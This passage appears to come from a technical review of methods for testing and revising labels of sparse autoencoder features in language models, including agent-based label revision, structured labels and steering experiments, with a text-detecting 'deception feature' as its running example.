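Both methods would work for the deception feature. A tester could add "secretly" and "pretended" to honest stories, and rewrite the feature's strongest examples to keep the deceit but remove the typical vocabulary. The false negatives would be especially useful because they show which conditions the label leaves out.

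### Revising the label after the test

A failed test can also help improve the label. *SAEExplainer* builds such tests into training by rewarding labels whose texts activate the feature. Other methods revise labels one feature at a time.

#### Agents that test their own labels

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system called InterpAgent. For each proposed label, a language model writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that shouldn't. Software runs them through the model under study and scores the label on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the difference in average activation. The agent then looks at the weakest scores and proposes new labels. If labels with different meanings score about equally well, the system reports that the feature has several meanings.

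One feature's first label was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The revised labels all added that the text was informal French. For another feature, neither "coding snippets and equations" nor "terms related to medical research" was clearly the better label, so the system reported both.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the original label with the revised ones for each feature. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the process, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the original competed against up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good and ranked at random, a revision would come first 80% of the time. Labels that resemble each other would lower that figure somewhat, so the win rates could still reflect a real improvement.

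The agent also chooses its revisions using the same measures that decide the winner. A tester who wants to trust the final label should hold back some texts until the revisions are finished.

#### Labels in a stricter language

A vague label is hard to test because people disagree about what it predicts. *Semantic Regexes* replaces free-text labels with a small set of components. A *symbol* is an exact string, a *lexeme* covers the forms of one word, and a *field* covers a category of meaning. A *context* restricts any of these to texts on a certain subject.

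| Label for the feature | Should fire on |
|---|---|
| Symbol "deception" | "deception" only |
| Lexeme "deceive" | "deceive", "deceived", "deceiving" |
| Field "deception" | "fraud", "trickery", "lied" |
| Lexeme "report" in the context of deception | "reported" in a story about a false insurance claim |

Someone who finds that the feature doesn't fire on "deception" can reject the symbol at once, whereas people would argue about whether the same result rules out the ordinary label "deception".

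These labels scored about as well as ordinary ones on standard tests and were more consistent. When the explainer received different samples of a feature's examples, it produced an identical label 34% of the time, compared with 12% and 0% for two methods that use ordinary language. In the user study, 24 AI experts wrote three phrases that should activate a feature and one near-miss that shouldn't. For 9 of 12 features, the phrases they wrote using the structured labels separated activating phrases from near-misses at least as well as those they wrote using ordinary labels.

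However, the language doesn't fully separate names from instances. One feature that fired on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift was labeled with the field "musician". A reader would expect it to fire on "guitarist" too, which the researchers consider a wrong prediction. A field for deception could likewise cover mentions of deception, instances of it, or both.

#### Labels from annotated text

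The third approach uses human-assigned tags instead of an explainer. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by subject, and looked for the tag that best matched each feature. They counted a feature as active on a post if it fired on more than a set share of the tokens, and tried thresholds from 5% to 95%.

This method counts missed cases because users choose the tags without knowing where any feature fires. Jørgensen and Hansen measured each match with a calibrated F1 score. If $s$ is the feature's sensitivity and $q$ is the share of posts without the tag on which it is active, the score is

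$$F1^c = \frac{2s}{2s + \frac{1 - \pi_0}{\pi_0}\,q + (1 - s)}$$

The constant $\pi_0$ is the frequency assumed for every tag, which makes rare and common tags comparable. The value used, 0.001, penalizes false alarms heavily. A feature that is active on only 19% of the posts with a tag and 0.001% of the others scores 0.32, while one that is active on every post with the tag and 1% of the others scores 0.17. The method can therefore choose a feature that misses most of the posts with the tag.

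The reason for this choice is that users often don't tag a post's secondary subjects. A post can discuss Europe without having a "Europe" tag, so many apparent false alarms are probably correct. A low $\pi_0$ favours features that are active on posts where the subject is prominent.

Tags also describe a post's topic. A law student may tag a question "fraud" without committing fraud, and people who lie in a post don't tag it "deception". Annotated data can only separate instances of a concept from mentions of it if the annotators were asked to make that distinction.

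### What the feature makes the model write

The tests so far concern the text that makes a feature fire. A feature's effect on what the model writes next needs a separate test, because a feature can fire on one topic and promote words about another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on text about business and competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". If someone labelled this feature "war" because of the words it promotes, it might well stay at zero on the word "war".

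They wrote such output-centric labels in two ways. VocabProj multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation vectors into scores for each possible next token, then lists the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 random passages, then lists the tokens whose scores change most. In both cases, a language model turns the list into a label.

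Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the labels in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones, and the label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For the output test, the model being studied wrote three sets of text, one with this feature amplified and two with other features amplified, and another language model had to choose the set that matched the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

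Labels from top examples usually did better than output-centric labels on the input test and worse on the output test. For one group of Gemma 2 2B features, labels from top examples passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for VocabProj labels. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features and unrelated for 13. They described different but compatible aspects of the feature for 23, and the output label was more general for the other 23. A tester who reads only one kind of label could easily use the wrong name.

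### Do well-labelled features steer well?

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature one score for its input and one for its output. Both start from the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest firing tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model read "In my experience," and calculated

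$$S_{out} = P_{steered} - P_{original}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

Few of the Gemma 2 features in their sample had both a high input score and a high output score. A feature in layer 8 fired strongly on words like "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. When the researchers amplified it heavily, the model repeated "school", as though it had just read "primary". A feature in layer 22 promoted "hair" in several forms and had an output score of 0.81. When they amplified it moderately, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Its input score was zero, meaning that none of the tokens it fired on most strongly were among the hair words it promoted.

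This case is close to a real example of a feature that doesn't fire on its name. It shows that a feature can produce text about hair very well when "hair" isn't what activates it most. It isn't proof, because the feature could still fire weakly on "hair". An input score of zero also doesn't mean that the feature's firing pattern is meaningless, since it might fire on "her long blonde", for example.

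Arad and colleagues then removed features with low output scores and tested the rest on AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text on its fluency and on how well it expresses the intended concept and follows the user's instruction. Filtering raised the average score from 0.29 to 0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in layer 31. The original AxBench score for layer 20 was 0.19, so part of the improvement over that result came from repeating the experiment.

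Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with better label scores also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs for three language models and compared their rankings by label score and by steering. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.30. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better label score also steered better in about 65% of pairs. When they kept only features that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token, the correlation fell to about zero. The scores are averages for whole SAEs, so these correlations don't show how well any one feature's label predicts its effect.

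Jørgensen and Hansen's results are more favourable. On several forums, features labelled with their method steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, though prompting still worked better. Leaving out the output score when choosing features made only a modest difference. How well a label predicts steering therefore seems to depend on how researchers choose the feature and its label. Jørgensen and Hansen's way of choosing favours common subjects on which a feature fires often, and these may be the easiest to steer with.

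### Steering is no test of detection

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that successful steering would confirm the "ground truth" label of a feature. It helps rule out labels based on a pattern that exists only in a particular corpus, because such a pattern is unlikely to make the model write about the concept. But it can't show that the feature detects the concept, because detection and steering use different parts of the SAE.

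Whether the feature fires depends on the encoder weights $w_i$ and the bias $b_i$, whereas steering adds a multiple of the decoder direction $d_i$ to the activation vector. If somebody changed $b_i$ to −1,000, the feature would almost certainly never fire, but adding $d_i$ would change the model's text exactly as before.

Training links a feature's encoder and decoder, so real features aren't this extreme. But absorption leaves the same kind of gap between them. For example, if a deception feature does not fire on text about insurance fraud, adding its decoder direction may still make the model write about deceit.

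Steering also can't single out one feature. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features with directions similar to a probe's tend to steer about equally well. If one deception feature fires on insurance fraud and another on lies between friends, steering with either might make the model write about deceit, even though neither would fire on every kind of deceit.

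A feature can detect a concept even if steering with it fails, as the feature for "primary" shows. Someone who wants to use the deception feature as an alarm should check that it fires on instances of deception and not on near-misses. The label "say deception" should be tested with an intervention. If the label is correct, setting the feature to zero on the token before "deception" should make that word less likely to come next.
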